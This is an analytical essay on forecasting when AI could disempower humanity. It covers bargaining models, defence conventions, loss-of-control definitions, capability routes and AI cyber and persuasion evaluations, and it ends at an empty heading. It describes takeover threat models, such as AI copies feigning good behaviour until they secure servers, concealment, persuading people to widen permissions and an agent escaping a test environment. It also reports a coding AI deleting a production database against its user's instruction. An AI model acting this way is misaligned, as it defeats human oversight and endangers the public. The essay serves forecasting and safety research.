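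The same models also show how bargaining can fail. Imagine that an AI expects to win a war with 99% probability and humans think their own chance is 50%. If the winner takes everything, the AI will want about 99% of the world's resources and humans will want 50%. Let c be the share of all resources that each side expects to lose by fighting. Both would accept the same settlement only if

(0.99 − c) + (0.50 − c) ≤ 1,

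which means that c must be at least 24.5%. Unless each expects war to cost it about a quarter of everything, they will fight. The critics can answer that humans misjudge one another too and are still mostly at peace. But people have long experience of wars with other people and none of a war with AI, so their estimates could be much further apart.

Trust is a bigger problem. The two sides might find a division that suits both today, but a growing AI could take the rest later, and people would have no obvious way to hold it to the agreement. Carlsmith considers a similar compromise, in which people share power with misaligned AI because removing it would do too much harm, for instance if it controls powerful weapons. He doubts that this would be stable, since the AI would still have reasons and chances to increase its power.

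The objection is strongest when an AI has middling odds of winning, because trade offers it a safe gain and it could lose everything in a war. Trade appeals much less to an AI that is practically certain to win with few losses. The objection therefore lowers the probability of an attempt more for AI near the 25% threshold than for AI that is capable in Dung's sense. Other AI systems that would oppose an aggressor strengthen the objection by making near-certain victory rarer.

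Even if the critics are right, they have given a reason to expect fewer attempts to disempower humanity, but no reason to expect AI systems to become capable of it later. Peaceful trade could also gradually disempower humanity if AI systems lawfully acquired nearly all the world's wealth. Some critics accept that this could happen and consider it much better than a violent takeover.

### Common mistakes

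The most common mistake is to read a forecast of takeover as a forecast of capability. The superforecasters' 1% by 2070 is consistent with expecting dangerous AI before then, since the figure may be low because they expected people to notice the danger and take precautions. A planner who reads it as a sign that capable AI is far off, and postpones those precautions, removes one of the reasons the figure was low.

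People can also wrongly dismiss a correct forecast about capability because no takeover has happened. If a forecaster predicts takeover-capable AI by 2035 and the world is peaceful in 2036, many people will say she was wrong. She may have been, but the world would also be peaceful if capable AI existed and nobody had used it to attempt a takeover. Judging her forecast requires evidence about what the AI could do.

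People make a similar error with individual incidents. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment has shown that it can gain some access it was not meant to have, and perhaps that it has a motive to seek more. It may still be far from able to defeat a determined response from governments.

The attempt factor also has to include the motives of people who would use an obedient system to seize power, not just those of the AI. Better alignment could even make these people more likely to try, because they need AI they can rely on.

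Forecasts of "catastrophe" and "disempowerment" aren't interchangeable. If two people gave the same probability that humanity loses control, but differed on premise 6 as much as Carlsmith and the superforecasters do, their forecasts of catastrophe would differ by more than a factor of two.

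## Fixing the defences and the conditions of deployment

An AI's chance of taking over depends on the world it faces as much as on the AI itself. A definition of the milestone therefore has to describe that world, including the defences people have and the access they give the AI.

### Three ways to fix the defences

The simplest convention is to hold today's defences fixed. The forecaster asks when AI could take over a world with the security, institutions and technology of, say, the end of 2026. Because the threshold stays the same, she can measure models from different years against it, much as economists compare incomes in the prices of a single year. She has to name the year, since "today's defences" meant something different in 2022. Her forecast also doesn't predict when people will be in danger, because a future AI will face future defences.

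The second convention uses the defences that the forecaster expects people to have at the time. This comes closest to the real danger, but it requires another forecast, about security, public health and government, that may be as hard as the one about AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticises *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, for skipping this step. In the pessimistic version of that scenario, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI quickly gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He adds that his arguments become stronger the later such AI arrives, which makes sense because defenders would have longer to prepare.

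Buterin is right that anyone writing a scenario has to justify assuming that defences won't improve. But better AI won't improve every defence at the same speed. In a report on loss of control for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote a scenario by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in which an AI releases an engineered virus. People need months or years to produce a vaccine, even with friendly superintelligent AI to help. The friendly AI might design one quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time.

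The third convention assumes the strongest response humanity could mount, such as closing every large data centre and putting whole economies on a war footing. Critch and Krueger use an extreme version, in which everybody agrees to stop the AI. This convention normally gives the latest date of the three. It shows whether people could still win if they did everything possible, but not whether they would do it. Suppose governments could defeat an AI by cutting the power to all its computers within a day, but none has a plan to do so. The AI has not reached the threshold under the third convention, but may well have passed it under the second.

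A forecaster who wants to know when people will be in danger should use the second convention and publish the date for fixed defences next to it. The difference between the two dates shows how much of her forecast depends on defences that nobody has built yet.

### A threshold that moves

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that AI has a strength of 100 today and gains 15 a year, and that a takeover would currently need a strength of 160. If the strength needed changes by d a year, AI reaches it after t years, where

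100 + 15t = 160 + dt, so t = 60 / (15 − d).

| What happens to the defences | Yearly change in the strength needed | Years until AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| They stay as they are | 0 | 4 |
| They improve slowly | +5 | 6 |
| They improve as fast as AI | +15 | Never |
| Society becomes more dependent on AI | −5 | 3 |

AI improves at the same rate in every row. In the last row, people make a takeover easier by relying on AI for work they used to do themselves, which leaves them fewer ways to manage without it. If an all-out emergency response would add 60 to the strength needed for a takeover, AI would reach that strength in eight years instead of four with fixed defences, and in twelve years instead of six with slowly improving defences.

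When defences improve almost as fast as AI, a small change in their rate of improvement greatly changes the date at which AI reaches the threshold. If defences improve by 12 units a year, AI reaches it after 20 years, but if they improve by 14, it takes 60. A forecaster can't estimate that rate to within two units, so anyone who expects defences to almost keep up should give a very wide range of dates.

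The timing of improvements matters too. Suppose defences gain 75 every five years, an average of 15 a year. AI reaches 160 in year four, a year before the first improvement raises the requirement to 235. People are vulnerable for that year, then safe until AI reaches 235 in year nine. AI can therefore cross a moving threshold, fall below it and cross it again, so a definition should specify whether the first crossing counts. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for this kind of delay, in which consequential changes to AI systems arrive faster than people can assess them and respond. They point out that a lag need not be dangerous, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and developers can postpone a release until the safeguards are ready.

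No scale like this exists, and there is none for Sienicki and Sienicki's gap between capability and control either. They add that converting both to scores between 0 and 1 would not help, because the scores would still measure different things, and the choice of scale could change how fast the gap appeared to grow. The example shows only how the date depends on the two rates and can't be used to estimate the date.

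A single number can also hide the weakest defence. Suppose a society's defences rate 300 against cyberattack and 120 against biological attack. An AI rated 130 at both needs only one route that works, so it could succeed with a biological attack even though the defences average 210. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend keeping separate requirements for different kinds of failure. A forecaster can similarly estimate a date for each route and identify the earliest.

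### AI systems among the defences

Some definitions assume that nobody else has powerful AI, but under the second convention the defences include other AI systems that people could realistically count on to oppose a takeover. Being the attacker's rival isn't enough, because a rival might stop the takeover in order to carry out its own. Under the first convention, only the defensive systems that exist in the chosen year count.

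Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will help defenders a great deal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they observe that defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software before an attacker finds them. Google has already added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor would judge the danger in each field by the balance between attack and defence. They think it is a mistake to compare a future AI with unassisted humans, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

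"AI as Normal Technology" also gives reasons to doubt that defences will improve quickly. It argues that organisations adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm, often decades after the methods appear. It also describes a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If hospitals and power companies are that cautious about new AI, they will be slow to install AI defences too, and some of those defences will work worse in use than in testing. Forecasts should count only the defences that organisations are likely to have running by a given year, and should judge their strength by how well they work in practice.

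Defences may also fail together. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If they run on the same model and share its flaws, that could rise to one in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this "common-mode" failure, in which one weakness disables several systems at once, from a failure that spreads from one system to another, as when a power cut brings down communications. Using unrelated models helps with shared weaknesses, while backup power helps with failures that spread.

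In the numerical example, defences that improved by 15 a year kept AI from ever reaching the threshold. After ten years, a takeover needed a strength of 310 and AI had 250. But all the improvement might have come from defensive AI built on one model, with a single flaw that would disable it during a takeover attempt. A takeover would then have needed only 160 throughout, and AI would have passed that level in year four without anybody noticing. If only half the improvement had depended on that model, AI would have passed the threshold in year eight.

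A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of such a flaw should report a 20% chance that AI reaches the threshold in four years and an 80% chance that it never does. A single average date would describe neither possibility. The risk is greatest when the defenders are copies of the system they guard against, because they may share whatever leads that system to attempt a takeover.

### What counts as losing control

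Governments and AI companies write more often about "loss of control" than about disempowerment, and they disagree about what the term means. Stix and colleagues compared existing definitions and found that some require AI more intelligent than people, or even superintelligent, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Definitions also differ on whether people lose control or merely oversight, and on whether they could regain what they lost.

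The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report defines it more narrowly, as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding AI recently deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers that incident, so by that definition loss of control has already happened. The incident falls well short of the report's definition, because people regained control easily.

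Stix and colleagues then looked at what writers describe when they imagine losing control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic cost. They used the results to distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a figure that the American government used in 2011 to identify national-level events. The deleted database belongs here, and Stix and colleagues would not call it loss of control.
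- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one, an AI that manages computer security locks out human administrators, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people slowly recover.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. The other four scenarios belong here.

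The cost estimates are very rough. For the security scenario, Stix and colleagues took the damage from two past hurricanes, scaled each up to the whole United States and averaged the results, which gave $13.3 trillion. They wanted to plot severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but used the same cost figure for both. As a result, their chart can't distinguish severe harm that lasts a week from lesser harm that lasts for decades.

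The cost measure might register no loss if people permanently lost control but stayed healthy and prosperous. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is uncertain. They do include Dung's argument about permanent disempowerment, but assign it the cost of extinction, which Dung considers its most likely form. Strict loss of control, as they measure it, is thus narrower than disempowerment, while bounded loss of control includes disasters from which people recover, so neither can serve as the disempowerment milestone.

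### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

The report is more useful on the conditions in which AI operates. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let AI escape control, or how much of each it would need, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on three factors outside the model. An AI assistant that manages a person's email illustrates all three.

The deployment context is what people use a system for and where they use it. A mistake by an assistant that handles newsletters and party invitations causes annoyance, but the same mistake could be fatal if the assistant handles messages whose disclosure would endanger someone's life. The place alone doesn't determine the stakes. An armed force might use one system both to transcribe old documents and to select targets, and only the second use is high-stakes.

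Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. In one setting, an AI assistant can open a single folder that only its user can add files to. In another, it can open every file on the computer, so it could attach a confidential document to a message. The assistant has the same abilities in both settings but can do more with them in the second.

Permissions determine what a system may do with its affordances. With the same email connection, the assistant might need its user to approve each message, or it might be allowed to send messages without approval. A permission is also useless without the matching affordance. For example, a system that may publish posts on a social network can't do so without a connection to the site.

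Together these factors make up what earlier sections called opportunity, and they change the AI's side of the comparison. Suppose a model has a strength of 100 with the access that businesses ordinarily give it, but only 60 when its users restrict it to a few tools. If the defences are fixed at 160 and the model's strength grows by 15 a year in either case, it reaches the threshold after four years with ordinary access and after six years and eight months with the restrictions. The forecaster must then leave those restrictions out of the defences, or she will count them twice.

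Stix and colleagues doubt that people will keep such restrictions for long. Companies and governments gain more from AI when they give it wider access, and they fear falling behind competitors who do. They therefore expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable enough AI has the access it needs to cause loss of control, or could obtain it. Loss of control would then require only a trigger, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. This state is close to a disempowerment milestone, since society can enter it without anything happening, though it also covers disasters from which people could recover.

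They argue that the trigger will almost certainly come eventually because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction, but that conclusion is too strong. A 1% chance of disaster every year adds up to near certainty over several centuries, but if the chance starts at 1% and halves each year, the total never reaches 2%. Most malfunctions also make a system less effective. In their own example, an old language model was asked about a strange string of characters and explained the word "distribute" instead, a fault that wouldn't help an AI defeat a government.

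### Whether AI has only the power people give it

Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the idea of a threshold that AI reaches by becoming more capable. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Rising capability leads to loss of control only if capable AI gains power and then acts against people's interests. People who worry about superintelligence usually expect the first step and try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can prevent capable AI from gaining power.

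"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that organisations will give AI systems power gradually, as the systems prove reliable in less important work. Its example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Self-driving cars gained access to public roads this way over more than two decades, and Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Organisations can also apply "least privilege", a computer security principle that gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs add further protection.

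If this is right, a forecaster can't derive the date of the milestone from trends in capability. The most capable model in the world might remain below the threshold for decades because people kept choosing not to give it enough power.

But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, which they think needs its own analysis. Control of armed force is one of the most direct routes to disempowering people, and governments at war may give an AI system that control before it has earned their trust. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of careful adoption therefore leaves out some of the decisions to give AI power that matter most to this milestone.

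The other reply is that a capable system might acquire access nobody meant to give it. Stix and colleagues think much more advanced AI could plausibly persuade people to widen its permissions, or get around the restrictions in ways people can't yet foresee, though they call this part of their case speculative. If they are right, the first step partly depends on capability, because limits that hold for one model may not hold for a better one. Good behaviour in minor tasks would also prove less about a system that understood it was earning trust.

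Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, use other AI to look for signs of deception, and rely on protections elsewhere if they miss it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they're wrong, requiring human approval will do less to limit what AI can obtain. This disagreement is about facts, and a definition shouldn't settle it in advance. Counting only the access people have granted assumes that their limits will hold, and letting the AI use any system connected to the internet assumes that they won't.

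A better definition would specify only the access the AI starts with. Estimates of its chance of success would then take into account any further access it could gain during the attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor could give a low probability and Stix and colleagues a higher one while still answering the same question.

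## Deciding which capabilities would be enough

Once a forecaster has fixed the defences and the access an AI starts with, she has to decide what the AI must be able to do. If AGI would be enough for a takeover and nothing much less would be, it is easiest to use AGI as a proxy for the capacity to disempower humanity, because AGI already has tests and published forecasts. Otherwise, she has to name particular abilities.

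### Outnumbering people

In his 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AI no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity. He supposes that AI can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer, and that copies of it coordinate, for whatever reason, to overthrow humanity. He compares the copies to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

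His estimate of their number relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, he assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy then needs 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year on the computation used for training is

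N = 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 300 million.

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, and they could find ways to run more copies on each machine, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

He chose figures for AI that arrives around 2036 and notes that a later date would make the number larger. By the same arithmetic, an earlier date could make it much smaller. If training human-level AI took only 10^27 operations and each copy still needed 10^14 operations per second, the developer could run about 300,000 copies for a year.

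The assumed ratio between training and running costs is also out of date. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that developers now improve results partly by having a model do more computation on each task. If reaching human level this way takes a hundred times as much computation per task, the same hardware can do only a hundredth as much work, and 300 million copies become the equivalent of 3 million. The first human-level AI might cost more than human workers, which would give people some time to study it before it spread. That time could be short, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 Epoch AI report summarised on the group's *Economic impact of AI* page. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in running costs would disappear in a little under two years.

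Karnofsky also simplified by imagining a single system that matches people at every kind of remote work, whereas real models are very good at some tasks and poor at others. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) therefore counted only work that AI could already do. It estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run the equivalent of about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

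The interval is wide because nobody knows how to convert a model's output into human work. GPT-5 produced roughly 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in a working day, that output equals the work of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million people. None of these "workers" could do a whole human job, so the figures are not an update of Karnofsky's 300 million.

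Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a newer version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that the hardware used to train a very powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Speed can make up for numbers, since two million copies working 25 times as fast as people would do as much as 50 million at human speed. But Amodei also assumes that each copy is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so his argument doesn't show that AI of ordinary human ability would be enough.

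People could respond to an attack by switching off the servers, so Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well until they have somewhere secure to run, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies might rent property for the copies, or the copies might use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. He doesn't think people could remove the danger by restricting human-level AI to a small part of the world's computers, because a single escaped copy would then find plenty of computing power to rent and little competition for it.

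The argument depends heavily on coordination, because Karnofsky's attackers include most of the AI systems that people would turn to for help. If only a third of the 300 million copies joined the attempt and the rest kept working for people, the attackers would face twice their own number of equally skilled copies, as well as the human population. Human-level AI is enough for a takeover by this route only if the copies are numerous, mostly on one side and safe from being shut down, and a test of general ability doesn't measure any of these conditions.

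### Whether a narrow system could do it

The forum post *What is your timelines for ADI (artificial disempowering intelligence)?* argues the opposite, that AI could take over without being general. An artificial disempowering intelligence treats the whole world as its environment and tries to change it to accomplish some task. People would lose control unless they intervened, and the system prevents them from doing so. The chess program Stockfish already meets every condition except the first, because its environment is only a chessboard.

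The post describes several such hypothetical systems. "PoliticalBot" can predict human institutions and manipulate them by email, but understands little else. It takes control of these institutions and has people improve it. "IndustrialBot" knows about energy, manufacturing, weapons and robots but doesn't understand language. It treats humanity as a rational opponent and defeats it as if in a strategy game. "ScienceBot" creates something like a virus without fully considering the consequences, and so accidentally stops people from interfering. "EconoBot" gains control of the economy by being useful, and then an undiscovered bug makes it replace people with robots. "ProgrammerBot" writes one of the other systems before people can turn it off.

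A commenter replied that most of these systems would almost certainly face intermediate tasks that require AGI or something very close to it. The commenter didn't list the tasks, but IndustrialBot, for example, would have to keep mines and factories running while people sabotaged them in ways it had never encountered. It also couldn't hire help, because it can't understand language. ProgrammerBot only moves the problem to its successor, which would need whatever abilities a takeover requires.

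The commenter thought PoliticalBot might be an exception, because it could act as a parasite on people's more general intelligence. It would not need to understand engineering if it could persuade engineers to work for it. A narrow system can make up for missing abilities this way only if it is good at dealing with people. As with the social acumen that Critch and Krueger describe, PoliticalBot's power would end once people stopped cooperating.

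How far AGI goes beyond what a takeover requires also depends on how AGI is defined. The post says AGI must be able to juggle and wash dishes in any house, abilities that are plainly unnecessary for taking over the world. Definitions limited to cognitive work, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', leave those abilities out, so the post's argument applies less to them. Another commenter thought AI was much more likely to help a very small group exploit everyone else, and that this would not require AGI. A forecaster who counts AI-enabled dictatorship as disempowerment therefore has a second reason not to treat AGI as necessary.

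### What extinction would take

A 2025 RAND study started from human extinction, defined as the death of every human, and worked back to the abilities AI would need to cause it. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

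They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are so numerous and dispersed that some would probably survive. They found extinction by disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team could not rule out a deadlier attack, but to cause extinction, AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

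Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but warming from gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide might not. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report, which calls deliberate warming with such gases "a true extinction threat", though the RAND team found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction:

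- the objective of causing it;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these requirements were missing. Only the last two are clearly capabilities, because the objective is a motive and control of physical systems depends partly on the access people have given the AI. A forecaster estimating only when AI will have the capability should ask whether it could gain that control, and account for the objective in the attempt factor.

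The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an AI could take control without killing nearly so many people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means, however slowly.

The example shows that an attacker can gain control by killing very few people, but Germany also had an army in the country, and its occupation ended five years later. To count as having disempowered humanity, an AI would need some equivalent of that army and would have to stay in power far longer. The Observatory's stronger objection is that RAND gave no reason why advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of threat. Finding three scenarios unconvincing can't confirm RAND's hypothesis, because a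 single convincing one would still refute it.

Causing human extinction takes more capability than disempowering humanity, partly because an AI that kills everyone has to keep working without the people who run its power supply. An AI that only takes control can keep those workers at their jobs, and can leave remote communities alone if they are no threat. RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore weak evidence that AI couldn't disempower humanity.

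### Who keeps the machines running

Today's AI needs a great deal of human work. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the most capable systems rely on expensive chips from one dominant supplier. Another dominant company manufactures the chips with equipment from other companies, and the data centres need large amounts of power and cooling. This dependence would shrink if capable AI needed fewer resources.

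In a January 2026 post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for the end of that dependence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power plants, mine raw materials and build chip factories. The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, since a model might be able to run the whole supply chain while people still did much of the work.

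Cotra debated self-sufficient AI with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). She thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, whereas he gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. They disagree partly about what limits robots. Cotra thinks it is mostly their intelligence, which better AI could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too, because robot hands are much less dexterous than human ones and a robot that breaks down every week is too expensive to use. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest.

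Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run a chip factory. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, other people might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks left behind, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's point is strongest for a takeover that happens before companies have had time to do that training.

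AI might not need robots at first if people did the physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will design robots and manage the human workers who build them, before robots and factories can produce more of themselves. Lee accepts that AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes nobody would tolerate being directed this way.

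The number of people needed to sustain AI systems matters because a few thousand would be much easier for an AI to control than tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. If automation reduced that to thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to fill those jobs. Lee thinks the number will stay much higher because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

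An AI that relies on human workers therefore doesn't need robots, but it does need the workers to obey. Suppose an AI seizes control while 20 million people still run its power stations, mines and chip factories. Workers who don't know what they are working for will carry on until they find out. Some of those who know may accept good pay, but others will have to be forced, which takes supervision and weapons. Dictators have ruled for decades over people whose labour they needed, so dependence on workers doesn't make a takeover impossible, though it does give people a way to end one if they can act together.

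A data centre stops soon after its power supply fails, but it can run for years without new chips. An AI that had automated its power supply but not its chip factories would have those years to replace the workers it still needed or secure their obedience. A forecaster should therefore require that the AI could either become self-sufficient in time or keep enough people working for it indefinitely, but not that it be self-sufficient before a takeover.

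AI could also stop depending on people by gradually replacing them in the economy, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. They add that markets might then stop maintaining infrastructure that people need to survive. Workers would help build such an economy for pay, without anyone deceiving or threatening them.

### What to put in the definition

A definition of the capacity to disempower humanity should name what the AI has to achieve. It must be able to gain control of enough physical resources, keep people from stopping it, maintain the machines it runs on, and stay in control. It can do each of these itself or through people and other AI systems. A list of particular weapons or skills would be a poor definition because it would leave out any route its author hadn't thought of. AGI is also a poor substitute, because a narrow system qualifies if it can get others to do what it can't, and a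 general system doesn't qualify if people can switch it off.

A forecaster who has only AGI dates can treat them as rough earliest dates for routes that rely mainly on industry or science. She shouldn't do this for political manipulation or for a small group seizing power, since either might require less than AGI. The table uses a definition of AGI limited to cognitive work. Its answers about whether AGI is necessary are judgements that evidence about real systems could change.

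| Route | Abilities required | Dependence on people | Is AGI necessary? | Is AGI sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outnumbering people | Human-level remote work, coordination between copies, concealment | High at first, for servers, power and allies | Yes, as Karnofsky describes it | Only with enough copies, mostly on one side and safe from shutdown |
| Political manipulation | Predicting and persuading institutions, dividing opponents | Almost total, since people do all the other work | Perhaps not | No, since people may refuse to cooperate |
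| Industrial and military strength | Engineering, manufacturing, control of robots and weapons | Low once robots can maintain the supply chain | Probably, or something close to it | No, since it also needs factories and machines |
| Scientific breakthrough | Original research and a way to produce the results | High until robots can do laboratory work and manufacturing | Probably, or something close to it | No, since a discovery may not give control |
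| Killing everyone | Control of physical systems, deception, reaching survivors | Help at the start, but none by the end | Probably, if it has to maintain itself | No, since AGI may still need human maintainers |
| Gradual economic replacement | Doing most paid work better or more cheaply than people | Falls as AI takes over more jobs | Perhaps not, if many narrow systems cover the work between them | No, since people may keep political control |
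| A small group seizing power | Replacing the soldiers, officials and experts the group would otherwise need | The group stays in charge but needs fewer supporters | Perhaps not | No, since the group also needs access and must defeat its opponents |

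## Reading safety tests, company thresholds and incidents as partial evidence

Nobody can safely test whether an AI could seize and keep control of the world, so researchers can test only some of the abilities it would need, such as breaking into networks, persuading strangers and finishing long projects without help. By December 2026 the best models were doing very well on several of these tests, and AI agents had broken into a real company during one of them. How much each result should change a forecast depends on the test conditions.

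### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and asks models to take them over. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

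AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished this network in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to prove that the newer version was better at it. But the newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Both networks were easy targets because the models started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems.

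AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

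The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every test with the internet off, so the models had fewer resources than a real attacker would.

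Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. It also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. It expects models that anyone can download to have similar abilities during 2027. The makers of downloadable models can't supervise how people use them.

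These results should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that AI could obtain unauthorized access. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could keep that access, because the test ended when the model obtained one administrator's credentials. In a takeover, the defenders could then disconnect machines, restore backups and call for help.

AISI also tests abilities that an AI would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power and running a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on another machine. These abilities matter because the escaped copies in Karnofsky's scenario need somewhere secure to run. But an AI that can install a copy in a test environment may not be able to keep paying for hardware while companies and police are looking for it.

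### Persuading people

AI systems might also gain power by persuading people to hand it over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when they chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

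In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Measuring donations matters because people may say they have changed their minds without acting differently.

The researchers traced the advantage to how quickly AI supplies large amounts of information. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching. Nobody imposes that limit in ordinary life, so the advantage is real. But a system that persuades through the speed and volume of its information may have less effect on people who already know the subject or have time to check its claims.

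Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The study doesn't settle that prediction, because giving to a children's charity is not plainly against the donor's interests. PoliticalBot, the hypothetical system that takes over institutions by email, would have to persuade officials to give up their authority. Those officials could consult colleagues first, and rivals with their own AI could argue the other side. The study is good evidence that AI could recruit some helpers, but only weak evidence that it could make whole governments surrender.

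### Finishing long tasks

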